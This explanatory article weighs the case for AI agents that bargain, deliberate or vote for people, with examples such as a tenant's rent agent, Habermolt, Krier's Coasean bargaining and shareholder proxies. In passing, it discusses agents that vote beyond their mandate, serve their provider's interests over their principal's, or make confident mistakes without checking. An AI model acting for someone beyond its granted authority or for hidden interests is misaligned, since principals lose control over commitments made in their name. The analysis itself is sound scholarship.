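# Personal AI Representatives: The Case For and Against AI Agents Acting for People, Communities and States

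## What an AI representative is and where the idea came from

An AI representative is an AI agent that speaks, bargains or votes for a person, community or state, often in their absence. Whoever it acts for is its principal, and the organisation that builds or runs the underlying model is its provider. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed that ordinary people should have such agents for public consultations, negotiations with neighbours or companies, and perhaps votes. Others would extend the idea to communities and whole countries. Supporters expect easier bargaining and wider political participation, and some hope the agents would protect people whose influence might otherwise shrink as AI takes over more of the economy and the state. Opponents doubt that software can speak accurately for anyone, or suspect that it will serve its provider first. Some think citizens cannot delegate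 political judgement at all.

An "agent" here is more than a chatbot. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a language-model agent as a large language model joined to other software: "actuators", through which the model acts, and scaffolding that can include memory, planning modules and checks on the model's own work. Memory and actuators matter most for representation, because the memory holds what the agent knows about its principal and the actuators determine what it can commit her to.

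### A rent increase and an absent tenant

*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, July 2026) begins with a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase. Suppose the landlord wants 6 per cent more from January, and the committee meets on Thursday to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. One tenant, Joan, who pays £1,200 a month, is on a ship until the following week, so she sends an agent.

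To be useful, the agent has to know things about Joan that the committee does not. Her rent and the date her lease ends are on paper, but the agent has to ask her for the rest. She can manage another £48 a month (4 per cent), would go to £60 if the landlord replaced the boiler, and is half thinking of leaving in the spring. The questions the agent chooses can affect her answers. Low and Duys give the example of a parent considering a proposed social media ban for children, who leans towards the ban when asked how worried she is about children's mental health and against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Similarly, an agent that first asks Joan about the broken boiler may well arrive at a different maximum rent increase from one that first asks about her savings.

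The agent may share only part of what it knows. It can tell the committee that Joan objects to 6 per cent and that her heating failed twice last winter. It should not mention the spring or the £60, since a landlord who knows about the £60 has little reason to settle for less. Its authority to agree to terms is narrower still. It may accept 4 per cent outright, or 5 per cent with a written promise on the boiler, but it may not sign a new lease on any terms. Afterwards it must tell Joan how it voted, what it disclosed, where it guessed, what the others said that might change her mind, and how long she has to undo anything it did.

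The agent's mandate is the authority Joan has given it, with its limits. Fidelity is how closely the agent's words and acts match what she would have said and done herself. An agent can easily have fidelity without a mandate. Suppose that halfway through the meeting a neighbour proposes that the better-off households take a larger rise so that two pensioners pay nothing extra. Joan never mentioned this possibility. Even if the agent has enough of her views on record to predict correctly that she would vote yes, it has no authority to vote for her. Low and Duys accept that this concern applies to their own work, because being able to predict a person's preferences does not give an agent her authority to act on them.

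### Advisers, mediators and simulations

If Joan had asked a chatbot whether a 6 per cent rise was lawful and then phoned her own vote through to the chair, she would have used an assistant, which advises its user but leaves her to act. A representative acts in Joan's name without her doing anything further. The software doesn't always show which of the two a person is using, because one product can do both within the hour. César Hidalgo, whose "augmented democracy" is a forerunner of the present proposals, wanted a digital twin that could either inform a person's decision or make it for her.

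A mediator works for the meeting as a whole, so it would be failing at its job if it took Joan's side. The Habermas Machine, for example, is an AI system that drafts group statements from participants' written opinions and critiques. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that participants in a large British study rated it above human mediators. A mediator also needs Joan to take part, and she has not sent a submission. Even if the machine can process a thousand submissions, people must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so, as Low and colleagues point out, human attention limits how many can take part.

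The landlord might commission a model of Joan from her payment record and a demographic profile, to forecast whether she would pay the 6 per cent or move out. Several start-ups already build "digital twins" to predict how individuals and populations will behave; Low and Duys name Artificial Societies, Simile and Aaru. The landlord's model would not be Joan's representative, even if its forecast were good, because she never authorised it and cannot see or correct what it does.

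Political theorists have terms for this difference. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the common starting point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the views of representation she distinguished. Descriptive representation concerns how closely the representative resembles the represented. Formalistic representation concerns how the representative got the position and whether the represented can hold the representative to account. A simulation of Joan could resemble her perfectly without having any standing to represent her.

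Owning an agent does not make it a representative either. Moltbook is a discussion site, built like Reddit, where AI agents post and humans watch. Each agent has an owner, but according to Low and Duys, nothing ties its posts to what the owner thinks.

Low and colleagues call their alternative AI-delegated deliberation, a group discussion in which AI representatives take part in place of the people they represent. On their account, the person authors her own input, the agent acts while she is away, and she can inspect and correct what it said in her name. Building a way to correct the agent is easy, but getting people to use it is hard. On Habermolt, the public website where they tried the idea, only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion their agent had submitted, though some of the others may have been content with what theirs said. Low and Duys nevertheless argue that if people never come back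 to correct the agent, it stops being their representative and reflects the firm that built its model.

### The principal–agent problem

Anyone who appoints an agent to act for them faces the principal–agent problem. The agent's aims may differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The problem is much older than software. If Joan hired a solicitor, the solicitor might settle early to get on to the next client, and Joan would never learn that 4 per cent had been possible. Pitkin described political representation in these terms. The represented authorise someone to act in their name, then hold that person to account through sanctions, chiefly by voting them out.

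The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks the literature relies too heavily on sanctions, which often do not work. She contrasts a sanctions model, in which principals expect a conflict of interest and watch the agent closely, with a selection model, in which they focus on choosing an agent who already shares their goals. In the selection model, accountability mostly means that representatives explain their actions. Sometimes they simply report to constituents, but in what Mansbridge calls deliberative accountability, both sides ask questions and find out whether they still agree.

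Neither model fits an AI representative very well. Software can keep a complete record of what it said, which few solicitors do, so hidden action looks easier to deal with. But a record helps only if Joan reads it, and the point of having an agent is that she need not follow what it does. She can do little to punish a program beyond switching it off or going to another provider. That leaves selection, but she is choosing a commercial product whose training she cannot inspect. The agent does not need income or future clients, but its provider has interests of its own, and these are the most likely source of a conflict of aims. Joan probably benefits more from a report she can question, in which the agent asks her what it should do about the pensioners next time, than she would from any penalty.

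### Delegate or trustee

Even if the agent's aims are exactly Joan's, it still has to decide what to do about the pensioners. A delegate follows the principal's stated wishes, so it would look for an instruction, find none, and abstain or try to reach the ship. A trustee acts on its own judgement of the principal's interests, so it would vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these two approaches as making contradictory demands that any adequate theory of representation has to face.

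Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of 3 November 1774. He was answering a colleague who had told the same electors that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. Burke agreed that constituents' wishes should have great weight with a member, and that he must always prefer their interest to his own. But he would not give up his judgement, telling them, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He argued that legislation is a matter of reason, and that binding instructions settle the conclusion before the discussion has begun. Under such instructions, the people who decide may be three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments.

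Burke's argument assumes that Parliament deliberates for one nation with a single interest, and is not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests. A rent negotiation is much more like the congress. When Joan's agent faces the landlord, she wants it to hold to 4 per cent, and Burke's argument gives no reason why it shouldn't. But when the tenants are trying to work out what would be fair to each other, an agent that no argument can move makes the discussion pointless, and Burke's objection fully applies. The same representative may therefore need to act as a delegate with the landlord and more like a trustee among the tenants.

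Two features of Burke's trustee do not carry over to AI. His member of parliament judges what is good for the whole country, even when that goes against Bristol, while a trustee for Joan judges only what is good for Joan. Burke also based the member's freedom to judge on his conscience, which Burke called a trust from Providence for whose abuse the member is "deeply answerable". It is far from clear what would take the place of that conscience in software.

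Pitkin did not want theorists to explain the conflict away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she recommended that citizens protect the autonomy of both the representative and the represented. In her formula, which appears in *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, representing people means acting in their interest and in a manner responsive to their wishes, and the representative should be neither an independent expert nor a mere commissioner.

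She also did not think that representing someone means imitating them. Suppose Joan, on the tenants' committee, is poor at sums and would have misread an offer that hid part of the rise in a service charge. An agent that imitated her perfectly would misread it too, and hardly anyone would want that. Jarrett and colleagues (2025), whose work Low and colleagues regard as the closest to their own, require only that the agent bring about the same collective outcome the person would have, which leaves it free to choose other words. Taken literally, this standard is lenient in a large group. If the committee splits nine to two, the agent can vote against Joan's wishes and still meet the standard, because the outcome is the same.

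### From mobile agents to language models

The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) starts the history with Joseph Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist who suggested in the 1960s that people and computers working in "symbiosis" could make better decisions than either could alone. Licklider's computer would work alongside a person who was present, and software that acts in a citizen's place came later. *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi, 2005) proposed using "mobile agents", programs that can move from one computer to another, to build applications for activities such as attending a political convention or voting for a candidate. Each agent would play a defined role. The stated aim was to simplify developers' work.

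Two years later Hilbert, in *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory*, worked through eight scenarios for democracy in a digital society and gave the most attention to one he called deliberationware. Software agents would feed every opinion voiced in a public debate into a common system, which would sort the arguments and mediate between those that still conflicted. Hilbert wanted to find the common will "without the need for delegation or representation", which makes deliberationware a mediator on a very large scale. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, count it among the early proposals for agents as political representatives, but it seems to fit that description poorly.

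Augmented democracy is closer to the present idea. Hidalgo writes in *Augmented Democracy* that he thought of it on 11 January 2018 in Santiago de Chile, while talking with friends and a newspaper editor who were worried about the future of democracy. Each citizen would have a digital twin that learned her preferences and predicted how she would vote on the bills before parliament. He wanted the first systems to be unofficial, non-binding experiments, and said the technology was not ready.

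Language models removed much of that obstacle. Gudiño-Rosero considers them well suited to the role because they can combine a person's stated preferences with political context, and because they handle ordinary language, so a citizen can explain herself in conversation. Competent agents came a little later. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a start-up won acclaim in mid-2024 for Devin, an agent that scored only 15 per cent on a software engineering test, but agents improved quickly soon afterwards.

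In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues called for "agent advocates", which would work for one user much as a personal lawyer does and resist the influence of large platforms. Fulay and colleagues suggested AI proxies for shareholders who do not vote that same year. The policy researcher Séb Krier wrote an essay about agents that bargain on everyone's behalf. Habermolt became public in 2026. Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, then ran a study with 746 people in which an agent interviewed each participant and argued for them in a discussion of AI policy. Gudiño-Rosero has meanwhile extended the twin from citizens to political parties, building it from agents that represent individual Swiss lawmakers.

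### Personal agents in late 2026

Anthis and colleagues observe that language-model agents are now widely used, both privately and in professions such as law and software development. Much of this use involves no representation. An agent that writes code for its owner, for example, does not speak to anyone on her behalf. Researchers have experimented with agents that do represent people, by attending meetings for absent colleagues, speaking in a user's voice or negotiating as delegates. Outside research, some people run their own agents with OpenClaw, which lets them choose the language model and the instructions. Habermolt admits these agents on the same terms as the ones it hosts. Habermolt is small, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations when Low and colleagues counted in May 2026.

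The site still gives agents broad permissions. The owner sets how often her agent looks for new discussions. The agent reviews the open ones and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her. Without asking her, it writes an opinion in her name, may draft a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks the proposed statements. She may be unaware of most of the discussions it joins. Afterwards she can edit or withdraw what it wrote, and a weekly email points her to a recent action with a high risk of having misrepresented her. Compared with the mandate Joan gave, this one has almost no limits on subject and relies almost entirely on correcting the agent's actions afterwards.

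This loose arrangement is tolerable while little depends on the result. Low and Duys suspect that low stakes also keep users away, because people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome will change nothing. The agents in the study by Anthis and colleagues divided an experimental budget among AI safety priorities, but no real money moved. An agent with authority to accept a 4 per cent rise would already have more effect than either group's agents, because Joan would then have to pay the increase every month.

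## The case for letting everyone's agents bargain

Joan's agent bargains with one landlord about one rent. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines agents like hers constantly making small deals, many of them with strangers whose lorries, building sites or late parties disturb the people the agents act for. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity in 2025. He thinks bargaining between agents could replace a lot of regulation.

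### Putting a price on harm

Economists call it an externality when a decision harms someone who had no part in making it. For example, a delivery firm sends a diesel lorry down a residential street to save time, and a child with asthma breathes the fumes. Krier draws on a 1986 paper by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz to argue that externalities are everywhere, because information is imperfect and many markets are incomplete. Governments usually respond with a general rule, such as a ban on lorries. Krier objects, following Friedrich Hayek, that no planner knows enough to write a good rule. A ban treats the family with the asthmatic child the same as a couple who are out all day.

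Ronald Coase suggested bargaining as another solution. If the firm saves £20 by using the street, and the neighbour would put up with the fumes for £5, any payment in between leaves both better off, and no official has to know either figure. More generally, according to the Coase theorem, if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the outcome with the largest total gain. In practice, people have to find each other, agree terms and make sure the other side keeps to them, and these transaction costs can easily exceed a gain of £15. Krier thinks they are the main reason societies fall back on the state.

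Agents would remove most of these obstacles. The family's agent would take the asthma into account and quote a high price for diesel vehicles. The lorry's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour, then pay or reroute the lorry. If a woman in labour needed to reach the hospital, her neighbours' agents would charge her nothing. Automated escrow and reputation systems would handle enforcement where a lawsuit would cost more than the deal is worth. There is little evidence yet that language-model agents can manage such contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a bargaining test for these agents, CT-Bench, and describes their use of self-negotiated contracts as largely unexplored.

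Agents could also bargain as a group. When a factory proposes to raise its emissions, Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming a single price on the residents' behalf. He is thinking particularly of poor districts, where a single resident has little bargaining power.

Krier would keep the state but have it do less. It would define property rights, run the courts that make the lorry firm pay, and forbid whatever cannot sensibly be priced. Krier would leave someone who plans to release a pathogen to law enforcement rather than bargaining. He also concedes that nobody can force a sovereign state to keep its bargains. Public records and automated audits would offer some protection by making it more politically damaging to break them, but they are far from a guarantee.

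### A developer and ten homeowners

Suppose a developer would gain £150,000 from building a block of flats that would cost each of ten neighbouring homeowners £10,000 in lost light and quiet. Her gain is £50,000 more than their combined losses. If the owners have the right to stop the project, she must pay each of them at least £10,000. Lawyers who charge £6,000 per owner would bring her bill to £160,000, so she gives up. Agents that do the same work for £100 per owner add only £1,000. She can compensate every owner and have £49,000 left, some of which she can share with them.

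So far the example supports Krier, who guesses that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing. But the owners can ask for more than 10. If each demands 16, the bill is 161 and the deal fails again, although everyone would have been better off at 12. Every owner would also like to settle last, because the last owner can try for much more. Once nine have settled for 10 each, the developer has 59 left before she would rather walk away, and the tenth owner can ask for nearly all of it.

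This is the holdout problem, which cheap agents do not solve and may make worse. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that classic models of bargaining assume impatient people, whereas an agent is limited by computing power and can keep negotiating for far longer. An owner might settle at 11 because she is sick of solicitors' letters, but her agent would not have that reason to settle.

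### The bargaining club

Krier's first remedy is a voluntary club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners do best to enter their true minimum, because an inflated figure might prevent the deal and would gain them nothing if it went through, since everyone receives the same "common clearing price".

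Whether that is right depends on how the software sets the price, which Krier does not specify. Suppose eight owners would lose 10, one would lose 8, and Ruth would lose 12, so the total is still 100. If the club sets the price at the average, Ruth gets 10 and ends up 2 worse off from a deal she had a right to refuse. If everyone must consent and everyone gets the same price, the price must be at least the highest loss anyone enters, which is Ruth's. The developer can afford 14.9 per owner, so Ruth gains nothing if she enters her true loss of 12 but gains 2 if she enters 14.

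Ruth does run the risk Krier describes, because she doesn't know what the developer can afford, but the risk may still be worth taking. Say she believes the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 per owner, and she expects the other owners to be honest. An entry of 12 succeeds 80 per cent of the time but earns her nothing. An entry of 16 succeeds only 40 per cent of the time but earns her 4 when it does, for an average of 1.6, and no other entry has a higher average. This developer's limit is 14.9, so it walks away if she enters 16. Other owners can also gain by exaggerating. With the same beliefs about the developer, an owner who would lose 10 and expects Ruth to enter 12 gains an average of 2.5 by entering 15, compared with 1.6 by telling the truth.

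If a developer needed only nine of ten houses, it could leave out the owner who named the highest price and pay each of the others that price. No seller could then push up her own payment, so owners could safely name honest figures. Flats that darken all ten gardens need every owner's consent, so nobody can be left out. *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2006) describes a one-price auction that gets honest figures by returning part of the revenue to the bidders, and the paybacks needed shrink quickly as the number of bidders grows. But its bidders are firms buying licences to use a shared resource, and each can buy without the others' consent.

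### Why larger groups do worse

When everyone has a veto, agreement gets harder as the number of parties grows, because the parties have private information. If they all knew each other's gains and losses, Coase's result would hold, as Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018) note. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) and *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) examine what happens when only the person herself knows what she stands to lose.

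Mailath and Postlewaite consider a group that can accept a proposal only if every member agrees. Each member's valuation is private and independent of the others'. They prove, under very mild conditions, that the probability of the group accepting an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that accepting is efficient. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, summarises the two results together as showing that no bargaining mechanism yields the efficient outcome in large economies with independent private information. That covers any procedure that agents might run, so long as each person keeps her veto and the payments must come from the project's proceeds.

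A larger version of the developer's problem shows why. A thousand owners are each equally likely to lose 5 or 15 if the flats are built, and the developer would gain 12,000. The owners' total loss will be very close to 10,000, so the flats are almost certainly worth building. Owners who lose 15 must receive 15. Those who lose 5 can also claim to lose 15, and only the fear of sinking the deal might stop them. That fear is real among three neighbours, but when there are a thousand, one more high claim hardly affects the decision. The developer therefore has to pay the low-loss owners about 15 too, which brings the total to about 15,000, more than the 12,000 she would gain.

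Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents faces the same difficulty internally. Before its agents can name a collective price, they have to find out what the members would accept, and each member has a reason to exaggerate, no matter if the coalition forms in a nanosecond.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a still broader conclusion about procedures that consider only what people report, not who they are. As the group grows, the outcome stops depending on what its members want, and either almost nothing changes or the change violates somebody's rights. This holds even if people know a good deal about their friends and neighbours, though not about strangers. One of their examples is American oil. When several owners drill into one field, running it as a single unit is more efficient, as was generally agreed. Yet in 1975,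 more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully run this way.

Pesendorfer found an exception when people's losses are correlated, for instance because they have all read the same research on a pollutant. A mediator can then learn something about each person from what everyone else reports, which in his model lets large groups reach the efficient outcome. But the optimal payment scheme compensates people with high losses only if everyone reports a high loss, so a resident with asthma would get nothing if even one neighbor reported a low loss.

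AI agents might help more directly if they could prove what their principals stand to lose, using medical records or a log of the hours the principals spend at home. Less of the relevant information would then be private. But Krier wants people to have complete privacy and control over the profiles their agents build, and Joan would want the same, because she wants to hide her maximum from her landlord.

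Some bargains fail even when the parties have no secrets. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is good for them collectively, because each firm's layoffs harm the others through the product market. An agreement among all the firms would fix this, but each firm does better by breaking away, even with free negotiation.

These problems don't apply to every deal Krier describes. A lorry can often take another street, which limits what the residents of any one street can charge, and a developer with several possible sites can make one group of ten owners compete with another. Making bargaining easier looks most promising in cases like these, and least promising where the developer has no other site and every owner must agree.

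### Taxing claims and charging for vetoes

Krier expects some owners to name absurd prices anyway, and he offers two further remedies. One is an "option fee", modelled on a tax named after the economist Arnold Harberger, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of whatever price they claim. At 5 per cent a year, Ruth would pay 0.8 annually on her inflated entry of 16, or 0.6 on an honest 12. Lying would therefore cost her an extra 0.2 a year, and it would take eight years to cancel out the 1.6 she expects to gain. A higher rate would cancel the gain sooner, but Ruth would also pay more each year if she were honest about how much she minds. A pensioner who loves her house might have to understate her attachment to it because she couldn't afford the tax.

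As an alternative to the fee, Krier suggests that people who habitually overbid should lose voting weight. Presumably the other owners could then eventually sell without their consent.

His other remedy is to charge for vetoes. When homeowners block a project, the people who lose are often scattered members of the public who would have had lower rents or shorter commutes, and who never organise. Krier would have their agents add up the loss and require the blocking coalition to reimburse it. If future tenants would have gained 30 from the flats, the ten owners would owe 3 each for refusing. But the tenants' agents would have an incentive to exaggerate their principals' losses, so the problem of private information arises on the tenants' side too.

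Either remedy might be good policy, but both need an authority that can take money from people who have not agreed to pay, and Krier introduced the club as voluntary. In Lehrer and Neeman's terms, he avoids the standstill by accepting some coercion. He could fairly reply that a planning committee is also coercive, and cruder, since it either blocks a project or forces it through without compensating the neighbours. On that view, agents are a tool for better regulation, which is a more modest use than the one he first proposed.

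Krier also allows for decisions by equal votes instead of money. He suggests votes for matters such as neighbourhood character, although the developer in his own example pays the neighbours for their consent. A majority vote would remove Ruth's veto, but it would leave her 2 worse off if the others accepted 10.

### Who starts with the right

So far the owners have had the right to stop the flats. Suppose instead that the developer has the right to build them. The owners would then have to pay her more than 150 not to build, and since the flats cost them only 100, they don't. The flats go up either way, as the theorem predicts, but the owners receive at least 100 in the first case and nothing in the second. The initial allocation of rights decides who ends up richer, and bargaining between agents does not make that allocation fairer.

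Krier accepts this and calls the allocation a constitutional choice. He would start from the rights courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents will also improve.

Krier also accepts that the allocation can affect what gets built. People often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, which is called the endowment effect. If each owner would pay 10 to keep her quiet but wants 16 to give it up, the flats get built only if the developer holds the right. Krier leaves open whether an agent should report the 16 its principal feels or treat the difference as a bias and correct it.

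Poverty causes a harder problem. Krier himself gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the cash. He also observes that a polluter is more likely to get away with a monstrosity in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, and he expects coalitions of agents to help correct this. A coalition might well win the favela's residents a payment they would never get today. But if they need money more than people in the Hamptons do, they will accept a lower price, and the factory will still go to the favela. Krier also proposes publicly funded agents, which would help the residents bargain but would not reduce the poverty that lowers their price.

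### What economists expect from cheaper bargaining

Like Krier, Shahidi and colleagues (five economists, one of whom works for Amazon) expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically. They focus mainly on ordinary markets and are less confident than Krier about the result.

They do see large gains. An agent can compare thousands of products or employers where a person would look at a handful. It can choose the phone contract that fits its principal's actual usage, which would hurt firms that profit from customers' mistakes. Agents might also make better market designs practical. The deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, matches two sides of a market, such as applicants and employers, so that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The algorithm needs full rankings, and hardly anyone can rank a thousand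 jobs. An agent could work out the ranking from a paragraph about what its principal wants. It could also ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing anything about its principal's plans, provided both sides had committed their agents to routinely ask every permitted question.

It is unclear how people would share these gains. A firm that learns exactly what each customer wants can sell her something more suitable, or charge her the most she would pay. Firms might also respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. The internet is a discouraging precedent, since many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, and it largely failed to. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question.

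In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published discussion of their chapter, Rothschild worries that platforms will keep much of the gain by restricting which agents can communicate with their systems. He also objects to judging agents against an ideal, all-knowing bargainer instead of against the people they would replace. Someone who cannot say what she wants from a house would have the same trouble briefing a human estate agent. This is a reasonable defence against complaints that agents misread people's preferences, but it doesn't help with the holdout problem, because Mailath and Postlewaite already assume that people know their own valuations.

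### Friction and congestion

A reader commenting on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, objected that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them reveals how much a person wants something. A homeowner who gives up an evening to speak at a planning meeting shows that she cares about the flats. An objection from her agent takes her no effort, so it shows much less. The reader's own example was job applications, where AI has made it trivial to send customised CVs in bulk. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same effect with cover letters: each applicant gains by sending more, but the volume overwhelms employers and makes it harder to pick the right candidate.

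Krier's system contains part of an answer. An agent that pays to keep lorries away shows that its principal cares, though the payment also depends on how much money she has. This doesn't work for the ten homeowners, because they are naming a sum they would receive. Naming a sum costs them nothing, so Krier needs his option fee.

Too many messages can also stop a market from working. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports a simulation of a marketplace where customers look for contractors. Customers had preferences over six attributes, and matches were better when a language model inferred these from free text than when they were taken from a standard form. But when every customer also got an agent that could write to contractors, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, and net welfare dropped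 by 88 per cent. Most of the loss disappeared once prices were added, which let agents signal how strongly their customers wanted a match. This is a blog post about simulated people, and the exact percentages probably depend heavily on how the simulation was set up. Still, the result gives some support to Krier's scheme, in which prices are central. It also suggests that giving people agents without a pricing system could leave them worse off.

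Agents can also fail to agree on a price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a dozen agents asking for a licence to the same work at the same moment. The creator's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises the price, the other agents refuse to pay it, and nobody gets a licence, although a deal would have suited them all.

Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to deliberately reintroduce some costs, for example by charging for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets website owners charge agents for crawling their pages. Such fees keep traffic down, but they are also transaction costs, so they must be set low enough that they don't prevent the deals that agents were meant to make possible. The deal between the developer and her ten neighbours could bear a fee of up to 4.9 per owner. Above that, it would fail for the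 same reason it failed with the lawyers.

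## The case for AI proxies in politics

Krier would leave some public decisions to equal votes instead of money. But it takes time to find out what a proposal would do, and most people have little time for politics. Supporters of AI proxies, the usual name for AI representatives that vote, think citizens have plenty of opinions about rents, buses and schools but lack the hours to apply them to every decision a government makes.

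### Too little time and too few choices

Hidalgo points to two attempts at direct democracy online. Decide Madrid lets residents vote on how the city invests public money (€30 million in the round he describes). Madrid has millions of residents, but only a few proposals ever attract more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual has asked citizens simple questions about Senate bills for more than a decade, and each bill gets a few thousand votes. Both sites make voting easy, so Hidalgo concludes that people run out of attention, and that better communication technology won't help. Low turnout is weak evidence for this, because people would also stay away if they had no opinion or thought their vote wouldn't matter.

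Elections save time by bundling issues, so that a citizen picks one party, which then takes a position on everything. Gudiño-Rosero notes that these bundles are not guaranteed to suit the voters choosing among them. Suppose five voters face two parties, the Reds and the Blues, which disagree about rents, buses and schools. Three voters agree with the Reds on two of the three questions, but each sides with the Blues on a different one. The other two voters agree with the Blues on everything. If everyone votes for the party they agree with more often, the Reds win 3–2, yet three of the five voters prefer the Blue position on every question. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox.

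Gudiño-Rosero's data suggest that voters often want something their own candidate isn't offering. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Left-wing participants chose Lula's proposal over one missing from his programme only about 71 per cent of the time. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that it is well below 100 per cent.

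### From an alert to a vote

The most modest kind of agent would only tell people when to pay attention. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) observes that local government hearings affect many residents who have no time to attend. An agent could alert Joan when the council is about to discuss heating standards in rented flats, and leave the rest to her. It could also take part on her behalf, and Caputo would consider extending this to state and federal lawmaking. He hopes the law would then follow what people want more closely than it does now, when it depends on what their elected representatives believe they want. But he expects substantial benefits from alerts alone, and doubts that people should let agents completely replace human participation.

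In Hidalgo's augmented democracy, a digital twin predicts a citizen's votes from data she chooses to supply, such as questionnaires, her corrections of earlier mistakes and, if she likes, her reading and shopping habits. Only she sees her twin's prediction, while the public sees totals. If the twins predict that 30 per cent of people support a bill, 25 per cent reject it and 45 per cent abstain, the bill needs rewriting until enough people support it. The citizen can correct her twin, switch to another algorithm or withdraw her data at any time, and since the vote binds nobody, a late correction does no harm. Hidalgo thinks a country could adjust how much it delegates to the twins. If every twin simply copied the vote of its owner's member of congress, the result would be today's democracy, and the country could then let the twins make one decision in a million or most of them.

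In *Constituency-sized AI congress?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Helm-Burger (2024) suggested that constituents' agents should debate one another until they had drafted the best available compromises, which the constituents would then vote on. One commenter objected that the negotiations would become so complex that people could hardly audit their agents. A tenant might see that her agent had accepted a weaker rent cap without being able to tell what it got in return. Helm-Burger replied that constituents could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic, though this would presumably make them worse negotiators.

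*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes an AI agent that itself casts votes for a citizen. The agent can vote without consulting her if her past votes and conversations make her position clear, and otherwise it asks her. She can test it by having it guess her answers to real or invented questions, then set how often it must check with her. These checks protect her only if the agent's confidence reliably reflects its accuracy, because it won't ask her about mistakes it makes confidently.

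AI Frontiers describes a possible future with ballots of hundreds of items and, more speculatively, a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote, while their owners vote directly on the issues they care about most. It also predicts that political equality would improve. Poorer citizens vote less often, and a group that is a minority in every district may never elect anyone, so proxies would give both more of a say, provided everyone had access to an equally good one.

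Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that each person's AI agent vote on every piece of legislation. The owner decides how much freedom her agent has and when to take over. Lavi wants the agent to be like a lawyer, who brings expertise the client lacks, rather than a clone of its owner. Because legislation could swing with every change in public mood, Lavi would keep constitutional principles under a separate procedure. Lavi finds it harder to see how the system would start, because the leaders who set it up would have to give away their own power. Lavi's only reply is that a model nobody develops will certainly never be used.

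### Proxies for small shareholders

Shareholder votes may be an easier place to begin. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf with little idea of what these investors want. Some large managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, such as one focused on the environment or one based on religious guidelines. Each policy is again a bundle of positions, and few people use them. Only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined a pilot at the fund company Vanguard.

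In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose an agent for each investor in a fund. The agent would learn her views by asking about her background and values, then estimate how likely she would be to support each proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, weighted by the size of each person's investment. The agent would notify the investor of each vote and explain its reasons, and she could correct its understanding of her for future votes.

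The way the fund adds up the estimates can decide the vote. Suppose three investors own 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a fund, and their agents put the chance that they support a climate proposal at 45, 90 and 80 per cent. The weighted average is 62 per cent in favour. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, the largest investor counts as a no and support drops to 40 per cent. Fulay and colleagues allow either method. Asking the largest investor would surely be better, since an estimate of 45 per cent is little better than a guess.

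The law on who would be responsible for votes cast by an AI agent is unsettled. Still, most small investors don't vote today, so an imperfect agent would usually replace a fund manager's guess at what they want. The risk is greater for a citizen who already votes carefully, because the agent would replace that person's own judgment.

### A rent cap that fails by two points

Most ballot questions allow only a yes or a no. AI Frontiers points out that a popular idea can therefore fail because of a small flaw in its wording, and its supporters may have to wait years for another chance. A legislature, by contrast, can amend a bill and vote again.

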